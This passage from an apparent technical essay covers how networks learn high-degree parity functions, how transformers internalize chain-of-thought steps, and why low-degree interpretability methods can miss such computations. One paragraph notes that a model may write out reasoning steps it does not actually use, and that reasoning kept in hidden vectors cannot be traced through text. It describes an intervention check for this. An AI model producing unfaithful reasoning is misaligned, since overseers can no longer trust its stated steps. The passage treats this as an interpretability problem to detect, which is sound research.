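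Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, raised accuracy to 100 per cent within a few rounds, and responses grew from 1 token to 50. Long responses are always right and short ones are right only half the time, so long responses make up 25 per cent of all answers but 40 per cent of the correct ones. Training on the correct answers therefore makes the next round's responses longer. In the experiments, models began to write out the steps by default once long examples made up about a third of the data, so a single round can be nearly enough to produce this change. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) analyses reinforcement learning on parity mathematically, and each step is again a product of two earlier values.

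### Networks that no longer need the steps

Further training can move the whole computation into a single pass. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary two-layer ReLU network on the parity of 12 unknown bits out of 25, with a tenth of the labels flipped. At first, the network also received 11 hints, which were the parities of the first of those 12 bits, the first two, and so on up to the first 11. The last hint and the remaining bit determine the answer, so the task had degree two. They then replaced the hints with zeros one at a time, until the network saw only the 25 bits.

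The network learned the parity this way, while one trained from the start without hints failed. Mixing all the stages in random order also worked. The finished network's function has degree 12 and ideally no weight at lower degrees, so all 68,406 coefficients up to degree five would be zero. Flipping each bit once would still find the 12 relevant bits in 26 runs.

The same paper tested transformers on sums of 15 to 25 numbers modulo n. Training them to answer directly failed, but training them to write out the steps first succeeded, and gradually removing the steps often produced a transformer that answered correctly in one pass. A single layer could be enough. Prime values of n were harder, possibly because addition modulo a number such as 12 splits into additions modulo 3 and 4. Changing any one number in a sum of 25 changes the answer, and every wave in the cyclic expansion except the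 constant involves all 25 numbers.

After the steps were removed, the transformers often did worse on sequences whose sums were unusually distributed. Any explanation that replaces missing numbers with values from another distribution may therefore describe the network's behavior on inputs it no longer adds correctly.

Two theorems support the experiments. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can learn to do the steps internally and compute the parity correctly on every input. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, prove a similar result for transformers with several layers. They remove the steps in larger groups, so a parity of 16 bits takes 4 stages of training instead of 15. Both proofs fix in advance the part of the network that converts sums into parities, so training only has to find which values to add.

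### Explaining an answer after a long chain of reasoning

The parity results show that a language model's final answer can be a very high-degree function of the prompt when the model reasons at length before answering. Masking experiments that score a single next token can't rule this out, even if they find a very low degree.

The steps can also make the computation easier to explain. In a 50-bit parity, each written result depends on the previous result and one new bit, so 50 short explanations cover the whole computation. But tracing dependencies backwards shows only which features might matter. If a model writes x1x2 and then multiplies the result by x2, the final answer is x1, but the trace would also include x2. Finding out whether x2 matters requires changing it in the prompt and generating the entire chain again. This takes far more computation than a single pass, and it may need repeating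 because models usually choose tokens partly at random.

A model might also write out the steps without using them to reach its answer. This is possible in principle for the single transformer that Tsilivis and colleagues trained in *Learning through Internalization*, because it could either write out all the steps of a modular sum or answer immediately. To check, one can change an intermediate result, let the model continue from there, and see whether the answer changes.

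This check requires access to the model's internal states if the steps aren't in the text. Li and colleagues trained models to represent their intermediate steps as hidden vectors instead of words. This was 54 times faster than written reasoning and performed about as well. Each step in such a model may still have low degree, but a reader can't trace the steps through text.

### Do lower-degree terms give the features away?

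A defender of the proposal could reply that high-degree terms rarely occur alone. Functions with the staircase property have lower-degree terms by definition, and in the masking experiments, large interactions usually came with large terms for their subsets. The random biases that Cornacchia and colleagues study also usually give the relevant features degree-one terms. A method that uses only low-degree terms could therefore still identify the right features, even if it describes their combined effect badly.

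For example, if a network computes the parity of five bits that are each +1 three-quarters of the time, the covariance between its output and each relevant bit is 3/64, or about 0.047. About 5,400 recorded decisions are enough to put this covariance four standard errors above zero, without running the network again. This works on the biased data but not on uniformly random inputs.

There is also evidence that networks struggle to learn a high-degree rule without lower-degree clues. In *Unlearnable phases of matter*, Kumar, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained networks to generate the error signals of a simulated quantum error-correcting code on a 7 × 7 grid. Each error flips two signals, so the number of flipped signals is always even. At low error rates, flipped signals tend to lie close together in pairs, which gives the network a local pattern to learn. At error rates above 10.9 per cent,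 this pattern no longer reveals the overall rule, and the network failed to learn that the number is even.

But the reply has clear exceptions. Barak and colleagues' networks learned small parities from uniformly random bits, although these parities have no lower-degree terms to help. The conjunction of 20 features has every lower-degree term, but each coefficient is only about two in a million, far too small to detect from a random sample.

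The network that learned a 12-bit parity from hints is the hardest case for the reply. Consistent with the reply, it learned through low-degree terms, but those terms involved the hints. After the hints were removed during training, only the parity of the 12 bits remained, and it has no lower-degree terms for an explanation method to find.
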